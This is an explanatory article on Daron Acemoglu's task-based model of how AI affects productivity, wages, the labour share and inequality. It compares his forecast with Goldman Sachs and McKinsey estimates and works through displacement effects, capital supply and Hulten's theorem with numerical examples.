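# Acemoglu's task-based model of AI, productivity, wages and inequality

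## What the model asks and the ideas it uses

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates how much artificial intelligence will change productivity, wages and inequality over about ten years. Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2024 Nobel laureate, circulated it as a working paper in spring 2024, and the journal *Economic Policy* published it in 2025. He treats the economy as a set of tasks that either workers or machines can do, and works out what happens when AI takes over some of them and speeds up others. His estimates are for the United States, where much of the evidence came from, and cover all kinds of AI, though generative systems such as chatbots prompted the paper.

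### The forecasts of 2023

Acemoglu was responding to forecasts that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In one of them, Goldman Sachs's *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could eventually raise yearly world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion. They expected US output per worker to grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years.

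They started from a database of the work people do in some 900 US occupations and judged that AI could automate about a quarter of it. They then assumed that 7% of workers would lose their jobs and that most of these would find slightly less productive ones. Workers whose jobs AI could do only in part would become more productive, at the pace earlier studies had measured in firms using AI. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The boost is 0.3 points a year if AI can do nothing harder than skim a short article for its main point, but 2.9 points if it can analyse the cost of medical care across all US hospitals. The bank left the estimate out of its baseline forecasts because it was so uncertain.

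The other large estimate Acemoglu cites, from the consultancy McKinsey, is 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of extra GDP growth a year in advanced economies over the coming decade. The summary of McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* gives a wider range, 0.5 to 3.4 points of productivity growth a year worldwide between 2023 and 2040, for all technologies that automate work. Generative AI contributes only 0.1 to 0.6 of those points, and only if the workers it displaces move to work at least as productive as their work in 2022.

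Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it) by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He expects wages to rise little, inequality between workers to stay about the same and the gap between capital and labour income to widen. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024), gives the figure as 0.71%.

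Acemoglu's 0.66% and Goldman's 7% are not directly comparable. Acemoglu's ten years begin immediately, while Goldman's begin only once about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers reached that level of adoption about twenty years after their invention. Goldman also forecast output per worker, and Acemoglu's nearest equivalent is his GDP estimate of about 1%. McKinsey's low-end estimate for generative AI, 0.1 percentage points a year, is close to Acemoglu's because it also comes to about 1% over a decade.

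Goldman's forecasts for specific years were also much smaller than its headline figure. The National (2023) reported in October that the bank expected AI to add no more than 0.1 points to US growth before 2027, and Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the addition at 0.4 points by 2034. Still, 1.5 points a year for ten years would leave output per worker about 16% higher than otherwise, and differences in definition can't fully explain the gap between that and Acemoglu's 1%. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how much work AI will do profitably within the decade and how much money it will save on that work.

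### The terms, in one office

A task is a unit of work that contributes to output and that a worker or a machine can do. At a small lettings agency, which finds tenants for landlords' flats, the tasks include writing the advertisement, answering enquiries, showing people round, checking the applicant's references and drawing up the contract. A job is a set of tasks that one worker does for one wage, and the letting agent's job might include all five. Acemoglu's equations contain tasks but no jobs, so a worker in the model can switch from one task to another without any loss.

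Capital is the office, the cars, the laptops and the software, including any AI system that drafts the advertisements. Automation means shifting a task from workers to capital.

Suppose five agents let 500 flats a year, or 100 each. The agency buys more cars, so the agents waste less time on buses and let 120 each. Output per worker has risen by 20%, but total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by less because it accounts for the extra capital. If the cars add a quarter to the agency's capital, and capital earns 40% of its income, the extra capital accounts for about 10 of the 20 percentage points (a quarter times 40%), and TFP has risen by roughly the other 10. Some commentators use "productivity" to mean output per worker and others use it to mean TFP, which is one reason AI forecasts are hard to compare. Acemoglu prefers TFP as a guide to whether people are better off, because people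 have to consume less to fund additional machines.

The 40% in the example is the capital share, which is close to the figure for the US economy. The labour share is the remaining fraction of national income, which goes to workers. When the agency pays for software instead of an agent's hours, its labour share falls, even if the remaining agents earn as much as before.

Comparative advantage determines which tasks go to workers and which go to machines. In an hour an agent can write four advertisements or complete four reference checks, and the software can write forty advertisements or complete eight checks. The software is better at both, but suppose an hour of it costs five times the agent's hourly wage, counting the licence, the set-up and somebody to look over the results. For the price of an hour of the agent's time, the agency can then get eight advertisements from the software or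 four from the agent. For the same money it can get fewer than two reference checks from the software or four from the agent. So the software writes the advertisements and the agent checks the references, where the agent has a comparative advantage. If the software's cost fell below twice the wage, it would take over the reference checks too. Most changes in Acemoglu's model happen this way, with the boundary between machines' tasks and workers' tasks shifting as a machine becomes better or cheaper.

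The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily the economy replaces one task's output with another's. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the economy uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. A lettings agency cannot make up for missing viewings with more advertisements, so its tasks are complements, and σ is below 1. Acemoglu sets σ at about 0.5 for the whole economy, following the economist Anders Humlum's 2021 estimate. At that value, the economy uses only about 5% more of a task that becomes 10% cheaper, so spending on that task falls and the tasks that AI has not improved take up a growing share of the budget.

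This σ is easy to confuse with how easily machines can replace people. *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), illustrates the second idea with self-checkout tills, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable. In the task model, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task. Workers gain from machines doing other tasks only because output needs many different tasks, some of which people still do.

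Acemoglu assumes a competitive equilibrium. No firm or worker is large enough to set prices, every firm gives each task to whichever of labour and capital does it more cheaply, and the wage adjusts until everyone who offers work finds it. Unemployment therefore cannot occur in the model. A worker who used to write advertisements moves to other tasks when AI takes over the writing, and any harm appears as a lower wage. Acemoglu cites a version without perfect competition and reports that it does not materially change the results he discusses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that models of this kind compare the economy before and after a change but leave out the slow, costly transition, when displaced workers are out of work or have the wrong skills.

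### From multiplied skills to tasks

Economists did not always describe technology this way. The older account, which goes back to Jan Tinbergen in 1974, is a race between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schooling, which raises their supply. In its usual form there are two kinds of worker, and technology multiplies what each kind produces. The wage gap between them then follows

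$$d\ln\frac{w_H}{w_L} = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,d\ln\frac{H}{L} + \frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}\,d\ln\frac{A_H}{A_L}$$

where $w_H$ and $w_L$ are the wages of more and less educated workers, $H$ and $L$ are their numbers, $A_H$ and $A_L$ are the multipliers that technology applies to them, and $\varepsilon$ is the ease of substituting one kind of worker for the other (a different quantity from σ). More graduates narrow the gap, and technology that favours graduates widens it. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy put $\varepsilon$ at about 1.4 in 1992, and with a steady rise in $A_H/A_L$ the equation tracked the pay advantage of US graduates fairly well.

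The older model could not explain why the real wages of less-educated Americans fell notably over the four decades before 2020. When $A_H$ rises, graduates produce more while less-educated workers produce the same as before. Less-educated labour becomes relatively scarce, so its wage rises too. Technology in this model can lower the wage of less-educated workers only if $A_L$ falls, as if their tools had got worse. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) also object, in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, that the model requires more productivity growth than occurred. To produce the rise in graduates' relative pay between 1963 and 1987 with $A_L$ constant, $A_H$ would have had to grow by 11.3% a year. That would have added at least 1.9% a year to TFP, which in fact grew by 1.2% a year. The older model also does little to explain why production and clerical jobs in the middle of the pay range disappeared.

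A task-based model removes the difficulty because it allows technology to take work away from people. A welding robot does welders' work instead of making them better at it. The welders have to crowd into the remaining tasks, and their wage can fall while output rises. The fall doesn't require a large gain in productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if automation cuts the cost of a task by 30%, as industrial robots did, TFP growth of only 0.54% a year would account for the whole rise in graduates' relative pay. Acemoglu's forecast of a small effect on productivity therefore doesn't settle the effect on wages.

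The task-based approach developed over about twenty years. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied the idea to inequality. They argued that computers replace people in routine work, which a programmer can write down as step-by-step instructions, and help people whose work is solving problems and communicating. In 2011 Acemoglu and Autor built a model with three skill levels and a continuous range of tasks, in which each kind of worker specialises by comparative advantage, an idea borrowed from international trade theory. They distinguished technology that makes workers better at their tasks from technology that takes tasks away from them. In 2018 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added the creation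 of new tasks, and showed that the labour share can stay steady through long periods of mechanisation if this keeps pace with automation. The AI forecast uses their framework, with later extensions.

Evidence as well as theory supports the change of approach. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, divided US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth and followed their pay from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67% to 84% of the changes in pay between groups, far more than proxies for the older kind of technology, which multiplies skill and explained a few percentage points at most. These results are correlations, measured by researchers who developed the framework. They show how groups' wages changed relative to each other,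 and estimating the full effect on real wages needs further modelling.

### Four ways AI can act

In this framework AI can affect production through four channels. The first is automation, as when a language model takes over simple translation from a translator. The second is task complementarity, where AI makes people more productive in tasks they still do. For example, a programmer who gets standard subroutines ready-made can concentrate on the rest of the program and become better at it. The third is the deepening of existing automation, where AI improves capital in tasks that are already automated, such as IT security checks that software already runs. The fourth is new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that every programming occupation is new relative to the first half of the twentieth century. In the lettings agency, a new task might be auditing the software that screens tenants.

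The 0.66% figure includes only automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu sets deepening aside because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. His evidence is that occupations that score high for exposure to AI tend to score low for exposure to robots and for routine manual work.

Leaving out new tasks is a bigger limitation of the forecast. Acemoglu accepts that they could raise productivity by more than the channels he counts, and in the model they always raise wages and the labour share. He treats them separately, partly because some would do harm, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, and he doubts that AI research in 2024 was aimed at useful ones. Hatzius and colleagues were more optimistic and included a gain from displaced workers who find new positions. They cited a finding that 60% of today's workers are in occupations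 that did not exist in 1940.

Acemoglu also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science, although he mentions its role in predicting how proteins fold. He omits it because large advances of this kind did not seem likely within ten years. He made this judgement about the pace of research in 2024, and the model provides no evidence for or against it.

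## How the model divides tasks between workers and machines and sets the wage

Acemoglu's economy makes one final good, which stands for everything people consume or invest. Making it takes the output of many tasks, which he lines up from 0 to $N$. Total output is

$$Y = B(N)\left(\int_0^N y(z)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,dz\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $y(z)$ is the amount of task $z$ that gets done and $N$ is the range of tasks that exist. The integral adds up the tasks, much as a sum would over a list. $B(N)$ allows for new tasks that improve the whole process of production, and it stays constant until new tasks appear. When σ is 1, each task takes a fixed share of total spending whatever its price. When σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks matter most, and doing more of the others adds little to output.

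Workers or machines can supply each task:

$$y(z) = A_L\gamma_L(z)\,l(z) + A_K\gamma_K(z)\,k(z)$$

Here $l(z)$ and $k(z)$ are the labour and capital that firms assign to task $z$. Their productivities at that task are $\gamma_L(z)$ and $\gamma_K(z)$ respectively, while $A_L$ and $A_K$ multiply their productivities in every task. If no machine can do a task, $\gamma_K(z)$ is zero. The plus sign means that labour and capital can replace each other completely within a task.

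In the basic version of the model, workers differ only in how much effective labour they supply. For example, a skilled worker might count as one and a half unskilled workers in every task. Everyone therefore earns the same wage per unit of effective labour. Acemoglu introduces other differences between groups of workers only when he extends the model.

### Which tasks go to machines

A worker does task $z$ only if that is cheaper than using a machine:

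$$\frac{w}{A_L\gamma_L(z)} < \frac{R(z)}{A_K\gamma_K(z)}$$

The left side, the wage divided by what a unit of labour produces, is the cost of having a worker do one unit of the task. The right side is the same calculation for capital, where $R(z)$ is what a firm pays to use the equipment. At the lettings agency, software writes the advertisements because the right side is smaller for them, and workers check references because the left side is smaller for that task.

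The price of capital is $R(z) = R(K)\rho(z)$. Here $R(K)$ is the return that savers require, which can rise as the economy's total stock of capital, $K$, grows, and $\rho(z)$ varies from one kind of equipment to another.

Acemoglu orders the tasks so that workers' advantage over machines rises with $z$. Machines therefore do every task below a threshold $I$, where they are cheaper, and workers do every task above it. AI raises the threshold when it makes capital cheaper, or more capable, at tasks just beyond it. If wages fall, workers become the cheaper choice for some tasks that firms would otherwise have automated, which limits automation.

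Firms automate a task whenever the machine is cheaper, even by a penny. The number of tasks AI takes over is therefore a poor measure of how much money it saves.

### The wage and the labour share

Workers can move between tasks, so every task that people do has to pay the same wage. That wage equals the price of the task multiplied by the amount of it that one more unit of labour produces. Firms therefore divide labour between any two human tasks $z$ and $z'$ according to

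$$\frac{l(z)}{l(z')} = \left(\frac{\gamma_L(z)}{\gamma_L(z')}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −0.5. If workers are twice as productive at answering enquiries as at conducting viewings, enquiries get about 71% as many hours. Labour moves away from tasks that people do very efficiently because there is little demand for more of them.

Adding up the labour in all the tasks above the threshold, and setting it equal to the total supply $L$, gives the wage:

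$$w = \left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(BA_L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\int_I^N\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}\,dz\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

The wage depends on output per worker, on productivity common to all tasks, and on the range of tasks left to workers, which the integral measures. In the simplest case, where σ is 1 and the tasks run from 0 to 1, the wage is output per worker multiplied by the fraction of tasks that workers do. If output per worker is 100 and workers do 60% of the tasks, the wage is 60.

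Multiplying the wage by $L$ and dividing by output gives the labour share:

$$s_L = \left(\frac{w}{BA_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}\int_I^N\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}\,dz$$

Automation raises $I$ and shrinks the integral. If σ is 1, the first factor disappears and the labour share is the fraction of tasks that workers do. If σ is below 1, a rise in the wage can offset part of the fall, but never all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that automation always reduces the labour share, even when it raises wages, because all the spending on a newly automated task goes to the owners of capital.

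### The displacement and productivity effects

Acemoglu finds the effect of automation by asking how the wage changes when the threshold rises slightly:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{dI} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\frac{d\ln Y}{dI} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\frac{\gamma_L(I)^{\sigma-1}}{\int_I^N\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}\,dz}$$

The term before the minus sign is the productivity effect. Cheaper tasks raise output, which raises demand for labour in all the tasks people still do. The term after it is the displacement effect, the share of their tasks that workers have just lost. The same number of workers now has fewer tasks to do, so the value of an extra hour of work falls. Either effect can be larger.

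Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, with workers doing 60 and machines 40, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1. AI then takes over three of the workers' tasks and does them at 30% lower cost. Those tasks are 3% of the economy, so the saving raises TFP by about 0.9%. Workers lose three of their 60 tasks, a displacement effect of 5%. If the amount of capital is fixed, output rises by 0.9% and the wage falls by 5% minus 0.9%, or about 4%.

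The result changes if savers supply more capital whenever its return begins to rise. The table gives first-order figures, which are calculated as if the changes were small and leave out how they interact.

| Change | Capital stock fixed | Return on capital fixed |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| Capital stock | 0 | +14% |
| Output | +0.9% | +6.5% |
| Return on capital | +8.4% | 0 |
| Wage | −4.1% | +1.5% |
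| Labour share | 60% to 57% | 60% to 57% |

The labour share falls equally in both columns. When the return on capital is fixed, wages rise 1.5% and output rises 6.5%, so workers gain in absolute terms but lose relative to the owners of capital.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is good enough for firms to adopt but not much cheaper than the people it replaces. An example is a telephone system that handles tenants' enquiries for slightly less than the agents did. If machines had cut the cost of the three tasks by only 5%, workers would still have lost 5% of their tasks, but TFP would have risen by just 0.15%. The wage would have fallen by almost 5% if the amount of capital were fixed, and risen by only 0.25% if the return on capital were fixed.

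Wages are therefore more at risk from mediocre technology than from excellent technology. In the example with fixed capital, the wage rises only if machines do the three tasks for less than about a fifth of what workers cost, a saving of more than about 80%. Some past inventions probably saved that much, but the saving Acemoglu uses for AI is only about 27% of labour costs.

The size of the fall also depends on σ. At Acemoglu's value of 0.5, both effects double, and the same three tasks would cut the wage by about 8% with capital fixed. The 1.5% rise with a fixed return would stay the same.

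*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) simulates the model with fixed supplies of labour and capital over a wide range of automation levels. The wage rises with automation until the two effects balance, then falls. One reason to expect this is that the first tasks to be automated are those where machines have the largest advantage, so automating them saves the most.

In these calculations, all the adjustment falls on the wage, because Acemoglu assumes people offer the same amount of work at any wage. In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) found that with capital fixed, automation reduces employment and the labour share and may reduce wages.

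### Why the supply of capital decides the sign

In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, payments to workers and to the owners of capital use up all of output, so $Y = wL + RK$. A technology that produces more from the same labour and capital has to raise one of the two prices. If the return on capital cannot move, the whole gain goes to the wage. For small changes the relationship is

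$$s_L\,d\ln w + s_K\,d\ln R = d\ln \text{TFP}$$

where $s_K$ is the capital share. With $R$ fixed, the wage rises by the TFP gain divided by the labour share, which in the example is 0.9% divided by 0.6, or 1.5%. The same sum shows why Acemoglu expects little from AI for wages even in the favourable case. His ceiling of 0.66% for TFP gives a wage rise of about 1.1% over ten years.

With capital fixed, firms that want machines for the three new tasks have to bid them away from the 40 tasks that already use them. This raises the return on capital by 8.4%, so capital owners receive more than the entire productivity gain and workers' income falls by the difference.

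Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) credits Herbert Simon with the argument that technology could lower real wages in general only by making capital scarce and driving interest rates sharply upward. Caselli and Manning later proved a more general version with several goods and several types of worker. A comment under the post reported that Lukasz Rachel, Pascual Restrepo and a colleague had overturned the result by assuming that the supply of capital does not expand without limit at a given price.

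Whether the return on capital stays fixed in the long run depends on how people save. In standard growth models, households discount the future at a constant rate. They save more whenever the return on capital exceeds that rate, until the extra capital brings the return back down. Acemoglu mentions this case but also cites his 2024 work with colleagues, in which more general assumptions about preferences make the return tend to rise after automation. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) also finds that better AI raises the return on every kind of capital, and most of all on AI capital. Wages still rise in Yango's model, unless AI can replace labour far more easily than empirical estimates suggest.

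In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises the wage by 2.8% when firms can rent as much capital as they want at a world price. When the capital stock stays at its initial level, the rental rate rises from 0.158 to about 0.17, the saving from automating a task shrinks from 20% to 3% or 4%, and the wage falls by 9% to 10%. The fixed stock can be read as the short run and the world price as the long run, but the model doesn't describe how an economy gets from one to the other or how long it takes.

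Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat the transition as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. To keep wages from falling, a country has to invest a larger share of its output if automation is fast, covers many tasks, or displaces many workers relative to the output it adds. A country that already has a lot of capital also has to invest more, because a given amount of new investment adds proportionally less to its stock. A slow spread of AI would therefore help workers by leaving more time for investment and displacing fewer of them at once.

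### Wages in the long run

In *Capital and Wages*, Acemoglu (2025) lets firms choose which technologies to develop, so the amount of capital affects the direction of innovation. A larger capital stock can then lower wages by triggering more automation. Wages always grow in the long run because workers' productivity improves steadily, but a higher saving rate can reduce wages at first and permanently slow their growth.

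This complicates the reassuring result of assuming a fixed return on capital. In the simple model, new capital arrives after AI has taken over some tasks and gives the remaining workers more to work with. In the later model, new capital can also finance further automation.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that wages stagnate in the long run when tasks are complements, as they are at Acemoglu's σ of 0.5. In this model, data makes machines steadily more productive, which raises the value of the work people still do but also pushes workers into fewer and fewer tasks. In the long run, these two effects cancel exactly. When tasks are easy enough to substitute, automation can leave some of them to workers, and wages keep growing.

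The two papers differ mainly in what improves besides machines. Acemoglu assumes that workers' own productivity rises steadily alongside automation, which keeps wages growing. If only machines improve, nothing offsets the continuing loss of tasks.

### Making workers better at their own tasks

It may seem obvious that AI which helps workers, rather than replacing them, will raise their pay. In the model it may do very little. Suppose AI makes workers 1% more productive in all their tasks, so that $A_L$ rises by 1%, and the capital stock is fixed. Output rises by the labour share, 0.6%, and the wage equation gives

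$$d\ln w = \frac{s_L}{\sigma}\,d\ln A_L - \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,d\ln A_L = \frac{\sigma - s_K}{\sigma}\,d\ln A_L$$

With σ at 0.5 and the capital share at 0.4, higher output raises the wage by 1.2% and the fall in the price of workers' tasks lowers it by 1%, so the wage rises by only 0.2%. The wage would not change if σ were equal to the capital share, and it would fall if σ were lower than that.

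The same price effect applies to lettings agents. If AI lets every agent in the country show 10% more flats in an hour, landlords will not want 10% more viewings. The price of a viewing therefore drops by more than 10%, and an agent who conducts more of them can end up earning about the same. The wage rises a little because the economy as a whole has become richer.

Acemoglu's conclusion depends on the fixed stock of capital, just as the result for automation does. If the return on capital is fixed instead, a 1% rise in workers' productivity raises both capital and the wage by 1%. Acemoglu's first estimate of AI's effect on GDP keeps the ratio of capital to output constant, which would have the same result. His warning about wages therefore applies better to the first years of a new technology than to a decade in which investment has time to respond.

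The supply of capital also changes the effect on the labour share. If the amount of capital is fixed, output rises by 0.6% and the wage by 0.2%, so workers' share of income falls. Acemoglu concludes that tools which help workers widen the gap between labour and capital much as automation does. If the return on capital is fixed instead, the share doesn't change. In *Tasks at Work*, where firms can get capital at a constant cost, Acemoglu and colleagues call the effect ambiguous. They also note that a tool can lower the pay of the workers who use it, as when a better drill makes drillers more productive but customers don't want many more holes.

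Improvements to machines in tasks that are already automated always raise the wage in the model, because they raise output without taking tasks from workers or lowering the price of the tasks workers do.

### New tasks

New tasks appear in the model as an increase in $N$, and their effect on the wage is

$$\frac{d\ln w}{dN} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\frac{d\ln Y}{dN} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\frac{\gamma_L(N)^{\sigma-1}}{\int_I^N\gamma_L(z)^{\sigma-1}\,dz} + \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\frac{B'(N)}{B(N)}$$

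The middle term is the displacement effect in reverse, because workers gain tasks instead of losing them. The last term is negative when σ is below 1, because an improvement to the whole production process lowers the prices of individual tasks. But the improvement also raises output in the first term by enough to outweigh this loss. The total is therefore positive as long as new tasks add to output, which Acemoglu assumes.

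In the example with 100 tasks, suppose AI creates three more and people do all of them. Workers then do 63 of the 103 tasks, and their share of income rises from 60% to about 61%. Even if output stayed the same, the wage would rise by about 2%, and any gain in output would raise it further. Neither automation nor better tools can be relied on to raise the labour share in this way.

Acemoglu and colleagues find a matching pattern in data on US workers. A group that gained 10% more new tasks saw its wage rise 8.5% relative to other groups and its hours of work per person rise 26%. These figures again compare groups with one another and don't show that AI will create such tasks.

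### What the wage equation takes for granted

Tasks in the model are separable, meaning that how well one task gets done does not depend on who does the others. If software takes over writing an estate agent's advertisements, the agent spends the freed hours on viewings and is exactly as good at them as before. In practice, the agent may have learned about each flat by writing about it, or viewings may have been worth more because the same person could answer questions by email afterwards. If tasks depend on one another in this way, automating one changes the value of the rest, and counting the tasks that workers lose no longer gives the right wage effect.

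Workers and machines are also perfect substitutes within a task. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this as a simplification that fits a lot of modern equipment, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, which work with little human involvement. Programming and repairing these machines count as separate tasks that people do. Acemoglu reports that the results hardly change if workers use some tools of their own, provided their tasks still need less capital than fully automated ones.

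The assumption fits a chatbot less well than a welding robot. A programmer who asks a language model for a routine, corrects it and asks again is sharing one task with the machine. Acemoglu suggests treating such a case as a set of subtasks, some of which AI takes over. He says this would require modelling the subtasks explicitly, but he instead represents the result as a rise in the worker's productivity. The same software could therefore count as automation or as help for the worker, depending on how finely one divides the work. This choice affects the predicted wage because the wage formulas for the two cases differ.

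The model assumes competitive markets, so workers earn the same in any task they do. In many real jobs, workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because a union has bargained for it. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) shows that this gives firms a reason to automate those jobs first. Suppose a worker earns £30 an hour but could earn only £20 in another job, and a machine does the work for £25. The firm saves £5 an hour by switching to the machine, and the worker loses £10. The economy as a whole loses £5, because it spends £25 on the machine to free a worker who produces only £20 elsewhere.

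Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation of this kind causes larger wage losses and smaller productivity gains than the competitive model predicts, and that the gains could even disappear. They find evidence of sizeable losses of this type in US data for 1980 to 2016. This is in some tension with Acemoglu's remark in the AI paper that a non-competitive version would not materially affect his results. The two effects still have the same directions, but their sizes change, and the AI paper's forecast is about their sizes.

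## How savings on single tasks add up to economy-wide productivity

Acemoglu uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 to forecast productivity from the task model. If AI makes some tasks a little cheaper, TFP rises by the share of GDP spent on those tasks multiplied by the average cost saving. For example, if tasks worth 5% of GDP become 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 1%. For small changes in a competitive economy, this result doesn't depend on σ, the supply of capital or whether AI replaces workers or helps them, although the wage depends on all three. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, note that the result holds for any technology with constant returns to scale.

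The two inputs therefore determine the forecast. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula but reach a very different figure.

### Why moving workers around drops out

With constant returns and competitive prices, spending on all the tasks adds up to GDP:

$$Y = \int_0^N p(z)\,y(z)\,dz$$

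The price $p(z)$ equals the extra output that one more unit of task $z$ makes possible, so a small change in what the economy produces is worth $\int p(z)\,dy(z)\,dz$. The amount of a task can change because AI lets the same inputs produce more of it, by a proportion $a(z)$, or because labour and capital move into or out of it. If all capital rents for $R$, the change in GDP is

$$dY = \int_0^N p(z)\,y(z)\,a(z)\,dz + w\int_0^N dl(z)\,dz + R\int_0^N dk(z)\,dz$$

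TFP measures the change in output for given totals of labour and capital. Any hour that enters one task has left another, so the last two integrals are zero. Dividing by $Y$ leaves

$$d\ln \text{TFP} = \int_0^N \frac{p(z)\,y(z)}{Y}\,a(z)\,dz$$

The economy-wide productivity gain is the GDP share of the affected tasks times the average saving on them. Firms have already made every profitable move of labour between tasks, so an hour of labour is worth the same wage in every task, and reallocating it adds nothing to the gain. When an hour moves from writing advertisements to showing flats, the output lost and the output gained are each worth one hour's wage.

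The same formula applies to automation. If software does £100 of an agent's work for £70, it frees labour worth £100 elsewhere and uses £70 of capital, so the economy gains £30.

That £30 needs an explanation, because if the cost of software falls gradually, a firm will switch as soon as the software is a penny cheaper than the worker. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prove that when automation proceeds smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity in the task then grows at the machines' rate instead of the workers'. They estimate that in the US private business sector since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. At that rate, a machine that only just matched the worker's cost would be about 30% cheaper after ten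 years, even if wages and the return on capital stayed the same.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have removed 87% of the sector's TFP growth up to 2023. The evidence is weaker than the theory, because they dated the automation of each task by asking OpenAI's Deep Research. If the true pace was half of what it reported, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1.

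The formula still works if the saving is the total reached by the end of the decade. Acemoglu takes his saving from early experiments with AI tools, so his forecast is too low if the tools keep getting cheaper and better at the tasks they already do.

### Two tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and no capital. Twenty do paperwork, 80 do hands-on work such as nursing and building, and everyone earns the same. Software then makes paperwork 10% more productive. Paperwork is 20% of GDP, so the formula gives a gain of 2%.

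The exact GDP gain depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, GDP rises by 1.85% if everybody stays in the same job. People want only a little more paperwork when it gets cheaper, so moving some clerks to hands-on work raises GDP further. GDP is highest when about 0.75 of a worker moves (one clerk for three-quarters of the week), which brings the gain to 1.89%. Reallocation adds only 0.04 percentage points, which is why it can be left out of the theorem.

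### From TFP to GDP

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes investment more profitable:

$$d\ln Y = d\ln \text{TFP} + s_K\,d\ln K$$

If the capital stock grows at the same rate as output, GDP growth equals TFP growth divided by the labour share, or $d\ln Y = d\ln\text{TFP}/s_L$. With a labour share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by 1.1%.

Automation can make capital grow faster than output because it gives capital more tasks to do. In the earlier example of three automated tasks, where TFP rose by 0.9%, GDP rises by 1.5% if capital keeps pace with output and by 6.5% if the return on capital is fixed. In the first case, capital is still scarce, so its return rises by about 7.5%, while the wage falls by about 3.5%. Acemoglu's first GDP estimate assumes a constant ratio of capital to output, and his higher estimate allows for an investment boom.

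The extra GDP overstates how much better off people are because they have to pay for the new machines. If GDP is 100 and capital is 350, the ratio Korinek and colleagues use, a 14% rise in capital costs 49, so people give up consumption worth about half a year's GDP while the stock builds up. The new capital produces about 5.6 a year. At their depreciation rate of 5%, about 2.5 of that replaces worn-out machines, leaving 3.1, a return of a little over 6% on the 49 saved.

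Savers demand roughly the return that the extra capital earns to put off consumption, so investing leaves them little better off than if they had spent the money. The gain in welfare is therefore close to the 0.9% rise in TFP, although GDP rises by 6.5%. The same is true if foreigners lend the money, because the interest goes abroad.

### When the savings are large

Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny changes. The table shows how larger improvements affect the two-task economy, with σ at 0.5 and clerks free to change jobs. Doubling productivity raises output per hour by 100% but cuts cost by only 50%, so a forecast depends on which figure the forecaster puts into the formula.

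| Productivity in paperwork | Clerks left, of 20 | Formula with productivity gain | Formula with cost saving | Exact GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | 19.2 | 2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Doubled | 15.0 | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Up tenfold | 7.3 | 180% | 18% | 34% |
| Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 20% | 56% |

If the formula uses the cost saving, its estimate is too low for any value of σ. The economy could keep its old mix of tasks and use the workers it saved to produce more of everything, and it changes the mix only if that raises output further. Using the productivity gain instead makes the estimate too high when tasks are complements, because the formula assumes that paperwork stays at 20% of the economy, while its share actually shrinks as it gets cheaper.

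David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem to allow for this in 2019. They kept Hulten's formula as the first term and added a second for the change in the task's share of GDP. Writing $\lambda$ for the share and $a$ for the gain in logarithms, with a constant σ and one kind of input, the result is

$$\Delta\ln Y \approx \lambda a - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\sigma)\lambda(1-\lambda)a^2$$

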